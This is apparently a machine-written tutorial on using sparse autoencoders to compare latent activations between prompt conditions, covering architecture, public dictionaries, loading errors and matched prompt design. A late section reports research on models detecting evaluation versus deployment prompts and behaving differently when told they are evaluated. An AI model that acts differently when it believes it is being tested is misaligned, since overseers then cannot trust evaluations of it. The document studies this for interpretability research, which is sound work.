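# Finding sparse autoencoder features that differ between task conditions

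## What a sparse autoencoder measures, and what it means for a latent to differ between conditions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of active units, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers apply SAEs to language models because people can describe many of the units in words. For example, one unit might respond to mentions of dogs and another to legal language. Researchers often use SAEs to compare two sets of prompts. They run both sets through a model, record which units are active on each, and look for units that are more active on one set than on the other. This takes a few lines of code. The harder part is understanding what the units are and what a difference in their activity means.

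### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to this vector. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Many SAEs take the residual stream after one chosen layer as their input.

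Reading the vector one coordinate at a time rarely works, because a single coordinate or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which each property the model represents has its own direction in the activation space, and the vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the properties present, each scaled by its strength. If there are more properties than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, when one property is present, others appear to be slightly present too. This interference seldom does much harm if each property is rare.

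Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

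*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a still smaller example, in which a network stores two properties in a single number. Each property is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network keeps only $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first property is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, it recovers about 99% of the variance of each property, while the best linear reading recovers 50% however rare the properties are. So a method for undoing superposition needs a nonlinear step.

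### Encoder, decoder and loss

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract interpretable units from a one-layer transformer; according to Anthropic's summary of the work, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 of them. Later SAEs vary in detail but mostly fit the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write down. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, an encoder computes $z$, a vector with $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$:

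$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is a latent. The nonnegative number $z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on this token, and $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is its direction. A latent's encoder row and bias largely determine when it fires, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Comparing activations between two sets of prompts uses only the encoder. Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the model's activations, uses the decoder, so the two methods may lead to different conclusions about the same latent.

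Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The loss has no term for topics, tasks or human concepts, so any interpretability in the latents is a by-product of reconstructing activations from a small number of them.

Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. It is easy to train with, but it penalizes large activations as well as numerous ones, so the SAE learns activations that are too small. The L0 penalty avoids this by counting the nonzero activations. But the count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for ordinary training, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to use an approximate gradient near the jump.

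### Three activation rules, worked by hand

The function $\sigma$ converts raw scores, known as pre-activations, into activations. Three rules are common.

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest.
- **TopK** keeps the $K$ largest scores on each token and sets all others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no sparsity penalty.
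- **JumpReLU** gives each latent a threshold $\theta_j$. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged.

An invented example with two dimensions and three latents shows how they differ. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, let the encoder rows equal these directions, and set the biases to zero. Take a token whose activation is $x = (2, 0)$. This is exactly $2d_1$, so the right answer is that latent 1 is active at 2 and the others are silent. The pre-activations are the dot products of $x$ with each direction:

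$$2 \times 1 = 2, \qquad 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2, \qquad 2 \times (-0.8) = -1.6$$

The 1.2 is interference. It arises only because $d_2$ leans towards $d_1$.

| Rule (invented numbers) | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1.2, 0) | (2.72, 0.96) | 1.44 |
| ReLU, every encoder bias lowered to −1.2 | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 1.44 |
| TopK with K = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
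| JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets the false activation through. Lowering the bias removes it but also reduces the true activation by 1.2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU because its separate threshold removes weak scores without shrinking strong ones.

TopK has a quirk that matters for comparisons. Take a second token with both of the first two properties present, $x = 2d_1 + 1.5d_2 = (2.9, 1.2)$. The pre-activations are now 2.9, 2.7 and −1.6. JumpReLU reports latents 1 and 2. TopK with $K = 1$ reports only latent 1, and latent 2 reads zero although its property is plainly there. With TopK, then, a latent can go quiet in one set of prompts merely because its competitors got louder. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a public collection of SAEs, trained with TopK and afterwards switched to a fixed threshold, partly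 to stop latents from silencing each other. (Notice also that JumpReLU gives 2.9 and 2.7 where the true amounts were 2 and 1.5. A trained encoder can do better than this one, since its rows need not equal the decoder directions, but an activation is still an estimate.)

### Latents are not features

Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. Its width $M$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per token, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). TopK sets L0 in advance, but with the other rules L0 depends on $\lambda$ and has to be measured.

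The word "feature" is more ambiguous. He et al. apply it to the hidden units, while *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines a feature as an activation computed by one latent neuron. "Latent" also varies in meaning. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for the entire vector $z$. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define the two terms more clearly in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They define a latent as a learned component of the SAE, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that the component may capture. We can inspect a latent, but the claim that it stands for a feature is a hypothesis.

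The hypothesis can fail in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so no single latent could represent them. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE using one latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no structure. For the same reason, an SAE's width is not a count of the model's features, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading it as one.

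### Two conditions and a null hypothesis

Suppose a researcher wants to know what changes inside a model when the user asks for reasoning. For the first condition, she writes 300 prompts that pose a problem and ask for step-by-step working. For the second, she writes 300 prompts that pose other problems and ask only for the answer. She runs all 600 through the model and an SAE with a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 50, so about 0.15% of the dictionary is active on any one token. Every number in this example is invented, but the width is realistic because Gao and colleagues compared activation rules at that size.

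Each prompt has many tokens, and each latent has an activation on every one of them. Pooling reduces these to one score per latent and prompt, for instance the largest activation anywhere in the prompt. The result is a table of 600 rows and 32,768 columns. Within a column, the 300 scores from the step-by-step prompts are a sample from one distribution and the 300 scores from the answer-only prompts are a sample from another. Call these distributions $F_j^{\text{step}}$ and $F_j^{\text{answer}}$. The null hypothesis for latent $j$ is that they are the same:

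$$H_{0,j}:\; F_j^{\text{step}} = F_j^{\text{answer}}$$

A latent is differentially active if its null hypothesis of no difference between conditions is false. The researcher may claim this when her two samples differ by more than chance would explain. There are 32,768 such hypotheses, one per latent, so some latents will look different by chance alone.

The distributions describe prompts she could have written, and her 600 prompts are a sample from them. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly compare contexts, but they measure the distance between whole dictionaries. They define a context as a distribution of inputs, keep the trained SAEs fixed, and use the document as the sampling unit. The choice of unit matters because activations at different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated. If the invented prompts average 40 tokens, she has 24,000 token activations but only 600 independent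 observations.

In practice most people test something narrower than equality of distributions. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compute each latent's firing rate, the share of documents on which it is active, and subtract one dataset's rate from the other's. In the invented example, a latent that fires on 180 of the step-by-step prompts and 60 of the answer-only prompts has firing rates of 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40. Another common choice is to compare mean scores, which can give a different result. An invented latent might score 5 on a tenth of the prompts in one condition, 1 on half the prompts in the other, and 0 on all the rest. Both means are 0.5, so a test on means would miss the difference between the conditions, even though the firing rates are 0.1 and 0.5.

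### What a difference can and cannot show

A real difference establishes a useful association, which means that knowing the latent's score helps predict which condition a prompt came from. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on two collections with known differences: film descriptions sorted by genre and model answers written in different tones. They asked a language model to score how well the top five latents matched the known difference, with 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

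An association between a latent and a condition does not establish what the latent means. In that test, one of the top latents for an "organized" tone had a label about question-and-answer transitions in educational content. It differed between the datasets, as expected, but nobody would have guessed the cause from the label alone. Similarly, the activations of the invented latent with rates of 0.60 and 0.20 are consistent with a response to the request for reasoning, to the word "step", to longer prompts, or to a subject that is more common among the first 300 problems, since the two conditions use different problems.

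Failing to find a difference is also only weak evidence that there is none. The dictionary may have no latent for the relevant property, or the SAE may fail to reconstruct the part of the activation that encodes it.

An association also doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction to produce its answer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels: (1) the activations statistically encode the feature, (2) a given kind of decoder can read it accurately, (3) a method has recovered its true direction, (4) the reconstruction can stand in for the original activation, (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and (6) the whole account predicts cases it was not fitted to. Causal claims begin at level 5. A differentially active latent supports a claim at level 1, that the activations statistically encode the condition.

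Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs can close this gap. With ordinary prompts, we can observe only how the output responds to the variation those prompts produce, so a second model could match the first on every observed activation but respond differently along a direction in which those activations never varied. Every correlation, mean difference and rank test would be the same for both models, but the effect of pushing activations along that direction could be anything. In the paper's experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. The proof doesn't depend on this result, which is less striking because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten dimensions.

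Guo and colleagues also give an example. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance method selected 39 latents for this task. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, even though it changed the activations four times as much as zeroing the latent ranked 23rd. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often rankings mislead this much.

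## Choosing a pretrained dictionary and checking that it fits

A pretrained SAE works only on activations from the model, layer and site it was built for, so the choice of dictionary limits which models and questions a researcher can study. Few people train their own. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports using more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to produce a whole collection of SAEs. Training one SAE takes far less, and according to He and colleagues, a single A100 graphics card is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters. But a released dictionary has published scores to check against, and other people can look up the same latents.

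### Five public collections

Some of these dictionaries are for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and others are for instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to answer users. Llama Scope covers one base model and Gemma Scope covers mostly base models. Google later released SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for seven of its models. He, Wang and colleagues presented the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) and promised the weights "in the coming months", so it is worth checking that they are out before planning to use them.

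| Release | Model variant | Sites | Widths | L0 | Activation rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoders, all 32 layers | 32K, 128K | 50 | TopK in training, fixed threshold in use | SlimPajama, at most 1,024 tokens per document |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 base (2B, 9B, part of 27B); three layers of 9B instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention and MLP output on every layer of 2B and 9B base | 16K to 1M, the widest at a few layers | Several per dictionary | JumpReLU | Same distribution as Gemma 1 pretraining |
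| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoders, all layers | 16K and 256K; also 64K and 1M at four layers | Targets of 10 and 100; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | JumpReLU | Gemma 3 pretraining distribution; chats for the tuned versions |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all base except Qwen3.5-27B | Residual stream, all layers | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | TopK | In-house pretraining text |
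| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention and MLP output on all layers of 1.7B and 4B; residual stream on layers 0–8 of 8B | 16K and 65K for 1.7B | 80 and 160 for 1.7B | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu |

The MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. Transcoders count as one of the four sites, so they make up a quarter of the dictionaries.

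### Layer, site, width and L0

The residual stream is the natural place to look for differences between tasks, because a latent there can respond to a property no matter which earlier layer computed it. An SAE on an attention or MLP output covers only what one layer adds, so it suits the narrower question of where a difference arises.

The Gemma Scope 2 team gives similar advice to people looking for latents tied to behavioural traits. It recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four layers with the fullest choice of settings, which lie 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. It suggests a width of 262K (listed as 256K in the table) and an L0 between 30 and 60, but says widths of 16K and 65K may also be useful. This advice is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result.

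There is less evidence about which layer to choose. He, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions in Qwen3-1.7B, one layer at a time. The model kept most of its performance when the replaced layer was one of the first two, lost much more around layers 2 to 4, and then did gradually better at deeper layers. But the first layers may encode mostly simple local properties, and a request for step-by-step reasoning depends on a whole sentence, so a layer from the middle onwards is a better guess. For refusal, the same team settled on layer 18 of 28. It is best to pick the layer before looking at any results, because each extra layer adds thousands of tests.

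Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a site (the residual stream, attention output or MLP output). In the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, the attention output did worst, but Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than doing the same for attention or MLP outputs. They conjecture that an attention or MLP layer's output is a small part of the stream, so a large error in it does little harm, while an error in the stream affects everything downstream. If so, the increase in loss partly reflects how much the model depends on the site, as well as how good the dictionary is.

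The best width depends partly on the number of prompts. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0 and can have more specific latents. Llama Scope (He et al.) reports a latent for Brexit at 128K whose nearest counterpart at 32K responded to historical movements in general. (A general latent may also divide into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting.) But a wider dictionary spreads the same number of activations over more latents. The invented experiment with 600 prompts has 24,000 tokens, so at an L0 of 50 the average latent is active on 37 tokens at a width of 32,768, 9 at 131,072 and about 1 at a million. With a few hundred short prompts, most latents in a million-latent dictionary would be active too rarely to compare.

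A higher L0 improves reconstruction. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found no significant loss of interpretability at higher L0, although latents that fire often were slightly harder to interpret. An L0 near 50 is a reasonable starting point, and repeating the analysis with a second dictionary shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice of dictionary.

### Loading the dictionary correctly

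Most mistakes at this stage produce no error message. The program still returns a sparse list of nonnegative numbers, and some latents have sensible labels, so the results look fine. This can happen with Llama Scope because its weights were changed twice after training.

He and colleagues trained the SAEs with TopK, which kept exactly 50 latents active on each token, then replaced it with a fixed threshold at which 50 would be active on average over the training text. A simple token can now have 20 active latents and a complicated one 90. The change had almost no effect on sparsity or reconstruction in the 32 narrower residual-stream SAEs. Switching back to TopK restores the competition between latents, while using plain ReLU leaves a long tail of weak activations that the threshold should have removed.

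They also rescaled the weights. Activations vary greatly in size between layers, so in training the team multiplied them by a constant $S$ that set their average length to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. To make the SAE work on ordinary activations, they then divided the biases by the same constant:

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2}, \qquad b_{\text{enc}} \leftarrow \frac{b_{\text{enc}}}{S}, \qquad b_{\text{dec}} \leftarrow \frac{b_{\text{dec}}}{S}$$

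The weight matrices need no correction here because each latent's activation shrinks by a factor of $S$. Finally, they rescaled every decoder direction to length 1 and multiplied the matching encoder row and bias by the direction's original length. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and puts the activations of different latents in the same units.

An invented example shows the effect of a scaling mistake. Llama-3.1-8B has $n = 4{,}096$, so $\sqrt{n} = 64$. If the raw activations at some layer have an average length of 16, then $S = 64/16 = 4$. Ignoring the threshold, consider a latent whose encoder bias was −4 in training and is −1 in the released weights. On one token, the dot product of its encoder row with the raw activation is 1.5, so the correct activation is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. A user who normalizes the input again gets $6 - 1 = 5$, which is ten times too large. On another token,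 the dot product is 0.75 and the correct activation is 0, but the same user gets $3 - 1 = 2$. A user who combines raw activations with the training bias gets a negative value on both tokens, so the latent doesn't fire even on the first, where it should.

The hook point is the exact place in the model where the software reads activations. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final linear map, while the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs take them after it. Confusing the two is obvious when the vectors have different dimensions, because the program will stop. Reading the wrong layer is harder to notice. Gemma Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs number layers from 0, *Qwen-Scope* lists them from 1, and many libraries return the token embeddings as entry 0, which shifts every layer's index by one. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so an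 SAE for the wrong layer will still produce many plausible activations. Mistakes with Gemma's MLP outputs are also hard to notice, because the SAEs take them after a normalization step that doesn't change their dimension. Numerical precision matters much less. Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference between 16-bit and 32-bit inference.

The best way to catch loading mistakes is to run the SAE on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, ideally from its training distribution, and compare L0 and reconstruction error with the published values. If L0 is 400 and the paper reports 50, the SAE was almost certainly loaded incorrectly.

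### Instruction-tuned models and unfamiliar text

Most of the dictionaries in the table were trained on base models, but most experiments on tasks use instruction-tuned models. He et al. tested whether Llama Scope also works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Across all 64 residual-stream SAEs, they found no significant drop in quality except at the last layer, where both widths failed. For the 128K dictionary at layer 15, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one. They warn against reading the smaller increase as a better fit, because errors may raise the loss less on chat data.

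Lieberum and colleagues had a better control, since they also trained SAEs directly on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 answers with that model and reconstructed its activations with both kinds of SAE. The base SAEs were almost as good as those trained on the tuned model when judged by the change in loss, but further behind when judged by the share of variance left unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that tuning mostly re-weights properties the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. A base dictionary could miss those chat-specific properties without much effect on the loss.

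If the prompts differ in what they ask of an assistant, the difference between conditions may lie in the chat-specific properties that a base-model dictionary can miss, so it's better to use a dictionary for the tuned model when one exists. Gemma Scope 2 has one for every base SAE, which McDougall and colleagues made by continuing the training on real user prompts and the model's own answers. The earlier instruction-tuned SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on pretraining documents with chat markers around them, which resemble conversations much less. The base dictionary is still usable with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a null result is weaker evidence that the conditions don't differ.

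The error also rises on text unlike the training data. Of the types of text Lieberum et al. tested, Gemma Scope did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. He et al. trained their SAEs on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, then tested them on documents of 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on training data.

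Error also depends on token position in short prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the error in the residual stream starts close to zero, climbs quickly over the first few tokens and then keeps rising more slowly. If the step-by-step prompts average 50 tokens and the answer-only prompts average 30, their average errors will differ even if the dictionary suits both equally well.

### Massive activations

In language models, a few activation coordinates take far larger values than the rest at a few tokens, often including the first. These large values depend little on the text. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), early feed-forward layers produce them, and they create attention sinks (tokens that receive attention more or less regardless of their content).

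Since variance is an average of squared distances, a few enormous vectors can account for most of it. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance, then splits into two parts:

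$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported score is about $(1-w)$ times the error on everything else. If $w$ is 0.99, an SAE that misses 20% of the remaining variance still appears to explain 99.8% of the total variance. The worst real case was Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

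The problem also affects the latents. TopK training doesn't penalize large activations, so one latent pointing along PC1 does no better than several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Each training run finds a different set of these partial latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles make up about 1% of the latents that ever fire (38 to 106 per dictionary), and at most 2.6% of them reappeared in a second run. But they fill most of the top places in importance rankings. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match in another run.

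This matters less for comparing conditions than you would expect from those numbers. On four text-classification tasks, Delisle and Tan picked the 20 latents that carried the most information about the labels and trained a classifier on their mean activations, which is similar to ranking latents by their difference between conditions. Using SAEs trained with PC1 removed changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Max pooling is probably more vulnerable than mean pooling, because one huge activation at the first token can hide everything a latent does later in the prompt.

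Among the released dictionaries, the median error outside PC1 was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It was 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times for Qwen-Scope on unfiltered activations. When Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms at the layers they tested, Qwen-Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Its high ratio therefore comes mainly from scoring it on tokens that were excluded from its training.

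An SAE's output is unreliable on tokens of a kind it never trained on, so a comparison should leave out the same tokens as the training did:

- For Llama Scope, these are the markers for the beginning and end of a text.
- For Gemma Scope, they are those two markers and padding, and for its instruction-tuned SAEs also the fixed tokens that open the user's turn.
- For Gemma Scope 2, the published scores leave out the start, end and padding tokens, and the training largely followed the earlier method.
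- For Qwen-Scope, they are activations of extreme norm, most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The team gives no cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and all three worked.
- For the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, the training details mention no exclusions, although the authors skip the first token when steering.

Dropping the first token is enough in Llama-3.1-8B, where it cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so that model needs a cutoff on the norm. A further precaution is to exclude every latent whose direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, this removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the latents that fire. The exclusions have to be the same in both conditions, and it is worth counting how many tokens each condition loses.

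### Checks to run in each condition

Published scores are averages over general text, so they don't measure whether a dictionary fits two particular sets of prompts equally well. To check this, one can measure, separately in each condition, L0, FVU and the change in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the real activations. The numbers below are invented for the experiment with step-by-step and answer-only prompts.

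| Check (invented numbers) | General text | Step-by-step | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| FVU | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Change in loss | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

If the first column matches the published scores, the SAE has probably loaded correctly. The last column is worrying because the dictionary fits the answer-only prompts worse on every measure.

L0 is nearly useless for checking fit with a TopK dictionary such as Qwen-Scope, because it stays at 50 or 100 however badly the text fits. FVU divides the error by the activations' variance, so a set of very similar prompts can score badly even when the errors are quite small. Dividing both conditions' errors by the same pooled variance avoids this. Papers also define FVU differently. He et al. divide by the average squared length of the activations without first subtracting their mean, which makes the fit look better.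 If the squared length averages 100, the variance is 40 and the squared error is 10, their formula gives 90% explained and the usual one gives 75%.

The change in loss is best measured on the model's answers. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting an SAE trained on the base model into an instruction-tuned model sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts. They explain that instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write, so its loss on those prompts wasn't especially good to begin with.

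Unequal error can bias the comparison. With L0 at 58 and 52, the average latent fires about 12% more often per token on the answer-only prompts, and with enough data many latents will pass a significance test for that reason alone. Thresholds can make the problem worse. Suppose a property is present at a strength of 1.6 in both conditions and the latent's threshold is 1.5. If unfamiliar wording turns the activation slightly away from the encoder's direction and only 90% of the strength registers, the score is 1.44 and the latent outputs zero, as if the property were absent.

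Unequal error can also hide real differences that lie in the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher can test for this by training a simple classifier to predict the condition from the error vectors alone. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the dictionary is missing part of the difference.

When the checks give different results for the two conditions, the easiest first step is to match the prompts on length, language and format, since each can change the reconstruction error. If a gap remains, a researcher can compare only prompts with similar reconstruction errors and see which latents still differ. This test is rough because the error may depend on the property she is studying, but a latent whose difference disappears is a weak candidate.

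## Building the conditions and scoring each latent

In the invented experiment, the 300 step-by-step prompts and the 300 answer-only prompts pose different problems. If geometry is more common in one set, a latent for triangles will look like a latent for reasoning. A significance test can't detect this mistake, because the two sets do differ, so the researcher has to prevent it when she writes the prompts.

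### Matched pairs

The simplest fix is to use every problem twice, once in each condition, and change only the request. One prompt in a pair might begin "Solve the problem and write out each step of your working", and the other "Solve the problem and write down nothing except the final answer". This keeps topic, difficulty and layout the same in both conditions. Both requests have eleven words, but she should use the model's own tokenizer to check that they also have the same number of tokens. She also needs more than one wording of each request, since any two sentences differ in their particular words as well as in what they ask for. Ten pairs of requests, each used with 30 problems, give 300 pairs of prompts.

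Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose a latent's scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 in each condition, and the scores of the two prompts in a pair have a correlation $r$ of 0.75. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the difference between the two means is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n} = \frac{2}{n},$$

compared with $2\sigma^2/n = 8/n$ for unrelated prompts. The pairs are therefore as precise as four times as many unpaired prompts, provided that she analyses the difference within each pair.

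Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used a similar design to study how Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions. Each of Lee's 17 prompt families has a puzzling statement, three rewordings of it and a coherent control with much the same vocabulary. For example, "A square is drawn inside a circle" is the control for a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. To check that the controls were well matched, Lee trained simple classifiers to tell coherent prompts from the rest. A classifier that used only the number of tokens scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, and those that used words or strings of letters scored at most 0.52. The length check is worth copying, but the word check would always fail in the step-by-step experiment because the words of the request define the conditions.

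Lee points out that the comparison is still flawed because the two groups also differ in the role Lee wrote their prompts for. Every coherent prompt is a control, and every other prompt is an original or a rewording.

### Testing and deployment prompts

Matching is harder when the condition affects the whole prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) studied whether open models can detect that they are being tested. Test questions usually look like benchmark items, with a problem statement and answer choices, while real users write casually. Comparing ordinary test prompts with ordinary user prompts therefore confounds the purpose of a prompt with its format.

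An exploratory analysis of Gemma 3 1B used a dataset by Viliana Devbunova that has testing and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual format, which helps separate the effect of testing from the effect of format. The analysis listed the latents with the largest differences in mean activation between testing and deployment prompts. Three of these latents were more active on testing prompts overall, but their averages for each prompt design followed different patterns.

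| Prompt design | Latent 134 | Latent 547 | Latent 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, testing | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment (formal) | 27.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark format, deployment (rewritten) | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Casual format, testing | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment (formal) | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual format, deployment (matched) | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
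| **All testing prompts** | 42.1 | 23.1 | 6.2 |
| **All deployment prompts** | 36.1 | 15.9 | 1.3 |

Latent 547 has the largest overall difference of the three, at 7.2. But it hardly fires on benchmark prompts, and among casual prompts it is slightly more active on the formal deployment version than on the testing version. Nearly all of the difference comes from one set of deployment prompts, where its value is only 13.8. Nayan and colleagues interpret this latent as a response to question-and-answer scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with its low activity on benchmark prompts.

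Latent 15800 is much more active on testing prompts in benchmark format but less active on them in casual format. Averaging over the two formats gives a difference of about 4.9, which hides the change of sign. Only latent 134 is more active on testing prompts in every within-format comparison. Its smallest gap is 1.6, which could be noise, since the paper gives no spread for these averages.

When a nuisance property such as format can't be held constant, it helps to include every combination of format and condition, and to look at the difference between conditions within each format before averaging across formats.

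### A third condition and a held-out set

With only two conditions, a researcher can't tell whether one raises a latent's activation or the other lowers it. A latent that is more active on step-by-step prompts may respond to the request for reasoning, or the request for a bare answer may suppress it. A third condition can separate these explanations, such as "Solve the problem and write your answer in one complete sentence", which also asks for a particular form of answer but not for reasoning. A latent that is high in the step-by-step condition and equally low in the other two is a better candidate than one that is low only in the answer-only condition.

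Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with no system prompt, then with the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]". With the prompt, the share of answers that explicitly stated the problem's objective rose by 23 percentage points, and the share with structured step-by-step analysis rose by 22. Much of the change may come from having any such system prompt at all, rather than from being told about an evaluation, because the prompt "[You are being deployed in production]" also increased systematic breakdowns of the problem by 18 points and explicit plans by 17.

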